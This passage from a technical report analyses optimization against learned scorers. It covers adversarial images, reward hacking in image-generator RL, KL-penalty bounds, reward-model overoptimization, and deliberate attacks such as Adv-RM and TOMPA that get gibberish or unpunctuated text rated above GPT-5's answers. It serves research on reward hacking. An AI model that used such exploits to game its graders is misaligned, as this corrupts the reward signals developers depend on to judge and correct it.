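A linear scorer shows why this affects what a search finds. The worst change of up to $\epsilon$ per coordinate lowers the scorer's margin (the amount by which it gets an image right) by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Suppose one strong feature averages 1 in the direction of the correct label and 10,000 weak ones average 0.01 each. Ordinary training will use the weak features because together they carry a lot of information. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, a unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.01 to the average margin, but the worst change subtracts 0.02. A unit on the strong feature still gains 0.98. If the features vary independently within each class, the best weight for every weak feature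 under adversarial training is zero. The gradient then points along the strong feature alone, so raising the score requires changing that feature. Adversarial training has removed the weak features from the scorer, and these are non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues.

A strong feature may not be the intended one. Santurkar and colleagues note that a classifier may rely on the background in very simple tasks, as one of their robust classifiers for horses and zebras did. Raising that classifier's score for "zebra" could therefore change the landscape in the image.

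Each run also started from a random image drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real images of the target class. These starting images are blurry but already have typical colors and a rough layout, so they give the search a weak image prior.

Two measures of image quality gave sharply different results. The Inception Score, which is high when another frozen classifier is confident about varied images, was 259 for these ImageNet samples, 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator, and 332 for real photographs. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and where lower is better, the samples scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain the high Inception Score by calling their samples "essentially adversarial examples", which tend to fool other classifiers too, so even a recognizable image can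 have an inflated score.

### Why robust gradients look like something

Later researchers call the effect *perceptually aligned gradients*. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found it in classifiers made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over noisy copies of the input. The effect therefore doesn't depend on training against attacks. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) tested the converse and found that classifiers trained to have aligned gradients became substantially more robust to attack.

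Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation. Realistic images occupy a thin surface, or *manifold*, within the space of all possible pixel values. At any realistic image, the scorer's gradient splits into a part along the surface, which leads to other realistic images, and a part pointing off it, which leads to static. For small random noise $u$ of equal size in all directions, the score changes by about $u \cdot \nabla r$, so the share of the scorer's sensitivity (its average squared response to noise) that comes from off-surface noise is

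$$\frac{\|\nabla r_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla r\|^2}.$$

A scorer that barely reacts to off-surface noise, compared with noise in general, must have a gradient that lies almost entirely along the surface.

Robust training penalizes sensitivity equally in every direction, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that the off-surface part should shrink first because the training images all lie on the surface. Reducing sensitivity along the surface makes the classifier worse at telling classes apart, while reducing it off the surface doesn't reduce accuracy. In their experiments on small photographs, mild robust training did reduce off-surface sensitivity and left the rest roughly constant. They don't have a rigorous proof that this must happen.

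The explanation also predicts that too much robustness should weaken the effect, and it does. The paper measured alignment by comparing a classifier's gradient with the direction in which an image generator would move the same image to make it more realistic. Alignment rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level, then fell together with accuracy. The paper also proves that the gradient of an ideal classifier covers only the parts of an image that carry information about the label. If the background carries no information about whether an animal is a cat or a dog, even a perfect classifier's score won't guide a search to improve it.

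People who build image generators use this result. *Diffusion models* make an image by starting from noise and removing it in steps, and a classifier's gradient can steer each step towards a chosen class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reported better images with a robust classifier than with a standard one. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) adopts the same approach, citing a proof that a standard classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. Part of the reason is that adding the same function of the image to every class's raw score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where a search will go.

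### How much robustness is enough

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested 18 classifiers of small photographs without giving the search a helpful start. Each search began from uniform random noise and climbed until the classifier was more than 90% confident in the target class. Repeating this many times gave a sample of the images that a classifier accepts as, say, a cat. To measure how varied they are, the researchers took the variances $\lambda_j$ of the sample along its principal directions and computed an effective number of dimensions,

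$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

This number is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and 3,072 if the variance is spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values. For real photographs of one class, it is about 10.

| Accuracy under attack | Recognizable results | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (standard training) | None | About 3,060 |
| 43% | None | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class |
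| 60% | Dog, horse | 307 and 289 for these classes |
| 71% | Horse, dog, deer | 140, 133 and 80 for these classes |

A geometric argument connects the columns. For two points drawn at random from the unit cube, the expected squared difference in each coordinate is 1/6. If the accepted set lacks some dimensions, each missing one adds about 1/6 to the squared distance from a random starting point. That squared distance is about 509 for a set with 20 dimensions and only 2 for a set with 3,060, plus a term for the set's limited extent. With a standard network, the search therefore reaches an accepted image soon after leaving the noise, so the result still looks like noise. With a robust network, the search has to move farther, so the image has to change more.

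The dimension estimate partly reflects the starting point, since uniform noise has close to 3,072 effective dimensions and a search that barely changes the image will preserve them. Still, nearly every noise image is close to one that the network classifies as "cat". The table also shows that robustness comes in degrees. A network that withstood 43% of attacks still gave only noise, and even the best network gave recognizable results for only a minority of classes. The contrast with the 2019 pictures is probably due in part to their better starting images, though the datasets and stopping rules also differed.

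Modern image-and-text models have the same weakness. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a caption, matched to "a photo of a bedroom". They required a similarity of 0.6, twice what real photographs get for such simple captions. The images they found looked like noise, and the set of them had about as many dimensions as the set found for a caption of random letters.

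### Training a generator against a scorer

Many reward models for images are built on CLIP. Training an image generator against one generally doesn't produce noise, because the generator supplies both the starting point and a strong learned prior.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step as an action. The step is drawn from a normal distribution whose mean the generator computes, so REINFORCE applies as it does to any Gaussian policy, using only a score for the finished image. One scorer was a linear model on top of CLIP, fitted to 176,000 human ratings of images. Training the generator to maximize this score turned its naturalistic animal pictures into artistic drawings. The images people had rated highest were mostly artwork, so the generator had moved towards something the raters liked, though a user who asked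 for a photograph might not.

Another reward used LLaVA, a model that describes images in words, and measured how closely its description matched the prompt. The original generator never succeeded with the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike". After training on many combinations of animals and activities, it produced much more faithful pictures, including for that prompt. Black and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning that carried over from easier prompts. Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, although nobody had requested that style.

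With the same kind of reward, prompts that asked for a certain number of animals led to an exploit. The generator learned to write something resembling the number into the picture, and LLaVA treated the writing as the count. Security researchers call this a typographic attack. Unlike the static that fooled AlexNet, the picture is legible, and anyone can see what is wrong with it. The prior kept the search among images with visible content but didn't ensure that the content was correct.

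DRaFT, the method in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023), uses the scorer's gradient, as attackers usually do. It passes the gradient back through the denoising steps into the generator's weights. DRaFT raised scores from an aesthetics model more than 200 times as fast as reinforcement learning did. Passing the gradient through only the last step worked better than using all 50, apparently because gradients grow very large over long chains of steps.

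After training on rewards fitted to human preferences, the generator almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original did so less than half the time. In longer runs against the aesthetics model, its pictures improved at first and then became nearly identical. The best remedy was to shrink the change in the weights after training, which moves the generator partway back to its original weights and worked better than stopping early or adding a KL penalty.

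Clark and colleagues then used the same method to make adversarial examples. They prompted the generator for a mouse and rewarded it for an ImageNet classifier's confidence that the picture showed a cat. The generator kept the shape of the mouse and gave it cat-like texture. The update rule was the same one that had improved the raccoons, and only the relation between the prompt and the reward had changed. The result also works as a feature visualization, because it shows that this classifier depends heavily on texture.

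Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* that withholding the scorer's gradient is not enough to prevent exploits. They trained an image generator by reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences, an object detector, a model that judges whether an image fits its prompt, and a combination of the first two. Every version produced structural errors, such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. They also mention an earlier paper, which proposed that DRaFT would find more exploits than reinforcement learning because it uses the gradient.

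To find out why, they assembled 202 pairs of images, one with such errors and one without. The preference model scored the intact image higher in 108 pairs, close to chance, and an aesthetics model did so in only 84. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Unlike a wrong ranking, a tie doesn't push training toward deformed limbs, but it doesn't push training away from them either, so they may appear as a side effect of optimizing for something else.

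Hong and colleagues call all of this reward hacking, but their results are more mixed. On a benchmark that rates realism, the untrained generator scored 0.355, and the versions trained on a single reward scored between 0.410 and 0.475, so by that measure training improved the pictures despite the errors. Adding a scorer specifically for structural errors raised realism to between 0.555 and 0.576. The new scorer ranked 80% of the pairs correctly, so it also makes mistakes that a search could find. *PAST* (2026), a paper on making diffusion models more efficient, describes the general problem as unresolved and lists distorted structure, lost detail and uniform patterns among its effects.

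### Searches over text

Optimizing text can also produce noise, such as the gibberish that Zhang, Huo and colleagues got reward models to rate above GPT-5's answers. A fluency score can serve the same purpose for text as the image prior does for images. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) searched for prompts that strongly activate a chosen part of a language model, using gradients to suggest token swaps. They also scored each prompt's fluency, measured by the probability the language model assigns to it, and kept the best prompts at each trade-off between activation and fluency. These prompts show how much activation increases as fluency falls, which a single penalty would hide.

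For very short responses, every possible answer can be scored without an optimizer. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten public reward models, scoring every token in the vocabulary as a complete answer to questions that call for a value judgment. Models trained for similar purposes ranked the tokens quite differently, rewording the question changed the rankings, and common tokens tended to get higher scores than they deserved. Exhaustive scoring has no starting point, step size or prior, so any oddity in the results comes from the reward model and the question. However, reward models are trained on few one-token answers, and a token that scores highest on its own may not improve a full response.

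## How far training moves a policy, and what lies within that distance

A KL penalty constrains a language model roughly as a learned prior constrains feature visualization, so it should protect best against exploits that the reference policy almost never produces. How well it works depends on how many nats of KL divergence an exploit adds, which is fairly easy to calculate.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

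For a fixed prompt, let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average score minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy. To find the policy that maximizes it, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log[\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)] + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into $J(\pi)$ leaves

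$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Liu and colleagues derive direct preference optimization from the same formula.

The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that depends only on the score. If one response scores 1 point higher than another, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$ and 2.7 when $\beta = 1$. In practice, training code usually applies the penalty token by token. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it subtracts $\beta$ times the log-ratio of each token's probabilities under the trained and reference policies, and adds the reward model's score at the end of the response.

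Suppose the reference policy's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Multiplying by $e^{r/\beta}$ then raises the average score by $s^2/\beta$ at a KL divergence of $s^2/2\beta^2$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives

$$\text{gain in score} = s\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

and no other policy gains more at the same distance. A gain of one standard deviation costs half a nat, and a gain of four costs 8 nats.

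### The price of making a rare output common

Let $A$ be any set of outputs, such as all responses that contain a certain trick. If the reference policy produces them with probability $q$ and the trained policy with probability $p$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;\ge\; p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\ge\; p\log\frac{1}{q} - \log 2.$$

The first inequality holds because sorting outputs into two groups can hide differences between the policies but can't create them. A policy meets this bound exactly if it changes how often the trick appears but keeps the relative probabilities of outputs within each group the same. If the original policy uses the trick in one in a million responses, using it in every response requires a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. Using it in half of responses requires 6.2 nats, and using it in 1% requires only 0.08.

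Dropping a behavior takes much less divergence than acquiring a rare one. If the reference policy includes a necessary warning in half of its answers, a policy can drop the warning altogether with a divergence of 0.69 nats. The penalty also averages divergence over prompts, so a policy whose average divergence is 1 nat might have moved 100 nats on 1% of prompts and not at all on the others.

The simplest way to optimize against a scorer is *best-of-n* sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Rank the reference policy's responses by score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and call the rank $v$. The best of $n$ ranks below $v$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $v^n$, so its density is $n v^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is therefore

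$$\int_0^1 n v^{n-1}\log\!\big(n v^{n-1}\big)\,dv = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Choosing the best of 1,000 responses moves a policy 5.9 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 moves it 10.0. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 60,000 is about 4.3 standard deviations above average, close to the 4.5 that the optimal policy would reach at the same distance.

The calculation assumes that no two responses tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is in general only an upper bound. If a prompt has just two equally likely answers, for example, best-of-n can move the policy at most 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is. Best-of-n also can't make any response more than $n$ times as likely as before, so it is poor at finding gibberish that was very unlikely to begin with.

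### How quality changes with distance

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement of how much optimization a reward model can withstand. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing.

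They measured distance as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, set the initial policy's score to zero, and fitted one curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and between proxies. (The paper calls them α and β, but this report already uses β for the KL penalty.) Setting each derivative to zero gives the peaks.

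| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain has disappeared | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |
| KL divergence there, relative to the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

For best-of-n, the gold score reaches its maximum at $a/2b$, which one caption in the paper mistakenly gives as the maximum score.

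The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it successfully predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The curve for reinforcement learning is cruder. Its slope is infinite at zero distance, so it must be wrong for very small distances, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, so quality held up better as optimization continued. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers had expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started better, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers tested only those two sizes, and both policies date from well before models began to reason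 about their graders.

At a given distance, policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without one, but their gold scores were no better. The penalty just made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits how much optimization takes place but doesn't direct it towards real improvements.

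They also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either score, like the sideways drift of the Gaussian policy that learned from samples. Proxy score is a better basis for comparison. At equal proxy scores the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that human judges rated summaries from the two methods about equally at the same average reward, even though reinforcement learning had moved the policy farther.

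Exploits can be very close to the starting point. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among the first 10 answers, the proxy's top-scoring one was "A sponge". Among 100, a distance of only 3.6 nats, it was a grammatical sentence about a tornado. The proxy scored the tornado answer 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, while the gold model scored them −0.34 and 0.48. The proxy's top-scoring answer among 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold model also scored it above the sponge. By the experiment's definition, it is an improvement, though results for single questions are noisier than the averages.

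### The same pattern with human judges

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

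The gymnastics summary came from a policy about 250 nats from its reference. For a text of roughly 50 tokens, that is 5 nats per token, so a typical token was about 150 times as likely as under the reference policy. Best-of-n would need around $10^{109}$ samples to reach the same distance.

Hand-written formulas can fail this way too. ROUGE, for example, measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. When Stiennon and colleagues picked the best of up to 2,048 summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they used a reward model.

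### A string 1,340 nats away

Attackers who edit tokens directly can end up much farther from normal text. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found strings that a public reward model scored highly by repeatedly swapping tokens, a method designed for attacks on chatbots. The best string scored 2.24. Llama 2, the chat model they used as the reference policy, gave it a log-probability of −1,339.70, or about 10 nats per token over its 133 tokens.

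Now suppose a policy produces this string with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its KL divergence is approximately

$$\alpha\,(\log\alpha + 1339.70).$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$ this comes to 13.35 nats, while the average score rises very little. The paper gives the gain as $0.01 \times (2.2377 - 0.3329) = 0.02571$, but that product is 0.019. The printed total is correct if the reference policy's average score was −0.3329, so the paper evidently omits a minus sign.

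At the same distance of 13.35 nats, a policy could answer every prompt with a response from the top 1 in 630,000 of the reference policy's outputs. Those responses would also read like normal text.

| What the policy does | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Gives the best of 100 responses | 3.6 nats |
| Gives the best of 60,000 responses | 10.0 nats |
| Gives the searched string 1% of the time | 13.35 nats |
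| Writes the overoptimized Reddit summaries | About 250 nats |
| Always gives the searched string | About 1,340 nats |

A firm limit of 10 or 20 nats therefore keeps strings like this very rare. A penalty might not, because its size in points depends on $\beta$. Switching to the string entirely would raise the score by about 2.57 points and incur a penalty of $1{,}340\,\beta$, which is a net gain if $\beta$ is below about 0.0019. Gao and colleagues mostly trained with no penalty at all. In such a run, the policy is protected from this particular string because it will never sample it by chance. But it could still reach other nonsense through many small steps that each raise the score, as Zhang and colleagues' GRPO runs did when they started from scrambled tokens.

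### When rare errors are enormous

The searched string's score was only moderately high, too low to justify moving the policy far enough to produce it. Kwa and colleagues considered a scorer whose errors are occasionally enormous. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. If the reference policy's scores have this property, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

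The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold $t$ and raising the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$. Responses above the threshold then add at least about $c$ to the average score, and the policy's KL divergence from the original is roughly $(c/t)\log(1/P(r>t))$. How this divergence changes as $t$ grows depends on the tail of the original score distribution.

| Chance of a score above $t$ | Approximate cost of adding $c$ to the average | As $t$ grows |
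|---|---|---|
| $t^{-3}$ (heavy) | $3c\log(t)/t$ | Falls to zero |
| $e^{-t}$ | $c$ | Stays the same |
| $e^{-t^2/2}$ (roughly normal) | $ct/2$ | Rises |

In the heavy-tailed case, a policy can raise its average score by 10 points by scoring above a million once in every 100,000 responses and behaving like the reference policy the rest of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is then only about 0.0004 nats. If true quality has no such extremes, average quality barely changes, and the gain in score is almost entirely an exploit. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them.

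They also prove a more encouraging result. Write the score as $r = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the scorer's error. If the two are independent, both have light tails and $V$ has no upper limit, then average true quality under $\pi^*$ grows without bound as the penalty shrinks. Independence matters because the optimal policy's multiplier splits into two factors,

$$e^{r/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}.$$

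The first factor favors high quality regardless of the error. With normal distributions, it raises average quality by $\operatorname{Var}(V)/\beta$, which is the same share of the gain as in the linear example.

Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. By their theorem, there should then be no overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that error and quality aren't independent. This seems likely, since padding an answer can both raise a reward model's error and lower the answer's quality. They leave open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors, or that a stronger search would find such errors in public models.

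It isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of quality. In the paper's counterexample, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer makes large random errors on outputs of middling quality (between −1 and 1) but none on the rest. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs whose errors happened to raise their scores. As the search becomes more selective, average quality approaches a fixed limit. The paper gives this limit as 0, but it works out to 1.

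Kwa and colleagues also produced the heavy-tailed failure deliberately. They trained a small language model on a reward model's score plus an artificial bonus, which depended on how often the response contained the word "the" and could become extremely large. The training software automatically adjusted the penalty to aim for a small KL divergence. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that overused "the". Later, its responses were mostly that word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Capping the reward would have prevented this, but a cap can distort a reward whose real values are sometimes extreme, such as a trading program's profits.

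### Exploits that fit within the budget

With light-tailed scores and a tight KL budget, a policy can't make much use of improbable gibberish, but it can still use fluent exploits. A budget of 10 nats is enough to adopt, in every response, any habit that the reference policy shows at least once in 22,000 responses. Flattery, padding and unwarranted confidence are probably all much more common than that.

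Stiennon and colleagues found a good candidate when they tested their reward models on altered summaries. They added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher about 66% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model favored the original about 75% of the time.

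Many Reddit posters ask for advice, so a model trained on their summaries will often end with this kind of question. If it did so 5% of the time, training it to do so every time would move the policy 3 nats. The overoptimized summaries, at 250 nats, came from training against a reward model of the smaller size, and most ended with a plea such as "pls halp". The question and the plea may be versions of the same exploit, but a summary ending with the question would look normal, while anyone can see that something is wrong with the plea.

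The KL penalty measures how surprising a response would be from the reference policy, not how bad it is. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this difference becomes more serious as agents become more capable. The reference policy is usually a model that predicts what people would write. They show that when such a predictor is a Bayesian model of a trusted policy, staying close to it in KL divergence no longer reliably controls an advanced agent. Intuitively, the predictor has to leave some probability for behavior it can't rule out, including behavior the trusted policy would never produce. They say current systems were too weak to show this exact failure, but they found evidence in a fine-tuned language model that the theory could matter in practice. They propose replacing the principle in the title with "Don't do anything I mightn't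 do".

### What changes when developers refresh the scorer

A budget also limits real improvement, so developers may prefer to update the scorer as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose that training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains $(d/k)(a - b\log(d/k))$, for a total of

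$$d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

Refreshing the scorer therefore adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score but doesn't change $a$, which they interpret as reflecting ordinary noise in the scores. They expect the formula to fail if the rounds are too short.

The formula also implies that the peak is $k$ times as far out and $k$ times as high, so four rounds should quadruple the best possible gain. Later experiments suggest that this is too optimistic. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small language model for four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and optimized against it.

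In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. The KL penalty could hardly have prevented this, because $\beta$ was only 0.0001, which made the penalty at 200 nats just 0.02 points. When the policy was restarted from its original weights in each round, the collapse had disappeared by the fourth round and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. But for most versions of the method the gains had leveled off after three rounds, and every version still showed some overoptimization.

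Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, presumably in part because more data helps, as Gao and colleagues had already found. But reward models trained only on the latest batch also avoided the collapse, so having comparisons that cover what the policy currently writes matters too.

Restarting the policy in each round was the most reliable choice, even though it discards earlier progress. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Continuing the policy is closest to Gao and colleagues' calculation, which adds up the distances and assumes that every round begins with the same potential for improvement. By the later rounds, however, the continued policies had lost much of the variety in their responses, which left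 few alternatives for reinforcement learning to reward.

In both studies, the gold model supplied the new labels and also scored the results, so refreshing the reward model could only bring it closer to the gold model. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. If human labelers consistently prefer a confident wrong answer, each new reward model trained on their comparisons will favor it too.

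## Ordinary training and deliberate attack compared in experiments

An ideal comparison would run ordinary training and a deliberate attack against the same frozen scorer, with the same starting policy and update rule, so that the runs differed only in the feature that makes one of them an attack. Researchers have approximated this by changing the objective, the starting point or the part of the output that the search is allowed to alter.

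### Rewarding disagreement with a second scorer

Bukharin and colleagues changed the objective. Their attack, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that they also used for ordinary training. Let $r_1$ be the reward model under attack and $r_2$ a second reward model, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The policy's reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

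$$\begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x),\\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $T(x)$ is the starting model's average score on the prompt, and $C$ is large enough that missing this threshold is always worse than passing it.

The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. At $\lambda = 10$, lowering the second score by 1 point adds as much reward as raising the first by 10, so once a response passes the threshold, most of the remaining reward comes from a low second score. Ordinary training searches for the responses that the reward model rates highest, whereas Adv-RM searches for bad responses that the reward model still rates above average.

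For comparison, they trained a policy on the first score alone for 240 steps, three times the number that gave the best results. Four annotators then compared pairs of responses without knowing which method had produced each one. An attack counted as successful if the annotators preferred the response that the reward model had scored lower.

| Reward model | Ordinary training, run too long | Adv-RM |
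|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% |

Each percentage comes from only about 50 pairs, so the three figures for ordinary training are statistically indistinguishable, and the true rate behind the 100% could plausibly be as low as 94%. But even the smallest gap between the methods, 59 points, is more than seven standard errors. Two language-model judges also found more successes for Adv-RM on all three reward models.

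The attack found a different weakness in each model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70B Nemotron model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B Nemotron model gave them to responses without punctuation. The success rate counts these equally, although missing punctuation is a much smaller fault than gibberish. The attacks on the Skywork model showed some weak transfer, but attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other.

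TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, succeeded 13% to 20% of the time, no better than ordinary training. A deliberate attack with an unsuitable search method can therefore find as few classifier errors as a training run that has gone on too long.

Longer training would probably narrow the gap. The overtrained policies had trained for only 240 steps and still wrote many good responses. A policy optimized as far as Stiennon and colleagues' summarizer, which produced nearly uniform pleas for help, would presumably succeed much more often as an attack. Bukharin and colleagues tested only one length of overtraining per setting, so their results don't show how quickly the success rate rises with training.

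It is less likely that longer ordinary training would produce the same outputs as Adv-RM. In a synthetic version of the experiment, a large reward model defined true quality. When the researchers gave the two scorers equal weight in this version, the attack's success rate under their stricter criterion fell from 93% to 16%. Even a policy rewarded for disagreement mostly failed to produce very bad responses until the second scorer had much more weight. Ordinary training gives the second scorer no weight, and it keeps a fault only if the fault raises the score or accompanies something that does.

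Part of Adv-RM's advantage also came from selection. In the synthetic setting, the researchers generated four attacks per prompt and kept the one on which the scorers disagreed most. Without their filtering, the strict success rate was 73% instead of 93%, still far above the 3% for ordinary training on the same prompts.

### Starting from scrambled text

Zhang and colleagues' method, TOMPA, keeps an ordinary objective, the score from a single reward model. But it replaces each token the policy produces with another, according to a fixed table, before the reward model scores the response. The policy starts by writing normal answers, which reach the reward model as gibberish. Ordinary GRPO updates then make high-scoring responses more likely.

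The experiments used two tables. One shuffled the vocabulary at random. The other kept each token's number but matched it to the entry in a different model's vocabulary, as if someone had loaded the wrong tokenizer (the program that converts between text and token numbers). Training used 10,000 prompts from real conversations, and testing used eight responses to each of 100 other prompts. The target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

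| Text sent to the reward model | Average score | Responses scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled vocabulary, before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | n/a |
| Wrong tokenizer, after training | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Shuffled vocabulary, after training | +43.78 | 100% |

The reward model normally gives gibberish low scores, as the first two rows show, but the search found rare exceptions, similar to the "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues described for images. When a prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the trained policy produced a jumble of repeated strings such as "BrowserAnimationModule". This response scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. The results in both tables also held for a second reward model built on Qwen, though by smaller margins.

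The exploit depended strongly on response length. When the researchers truncated the wrong-tokenizer responses, their average score stayed below that of GPT-5's answers at every length up to 1,792 tokens. It then jumped from about 7 to above 30 at 2,048 tokens, the longest response allowed in training. A check that scored only the beginning of each response would have missed the problem.

A language model can in principle produce any sequence of its tokens, so shuffling the vocabulary only changes which sequences are likely at the start of training. An ordinary policy starts out producing normal text and would almost never sample this kind of gibberish. At 10 nats per token, roughly the figure for Kwa and colleagues' string, a 2,048-token response would be about 20,000 nats from the reference policy, though repetition would lower the total.

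Zhang and colleagues also turned off the KL penalty. They didn't report a run with the penalty on, or one with normal text and the penalty off, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from each change. The usual penalty compares the policy with its starting model before the table is applied, so here it would have kept the reward model's input close to the original scrambled text rather than to normal writing.

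Intent seems especially unimportant in the wrong-tokenizer version, because a developer who loaded the wrong tokenizer by mistake and trained without a KL penalty would run the same attack.

### When the gradient attack failed and training succeeded

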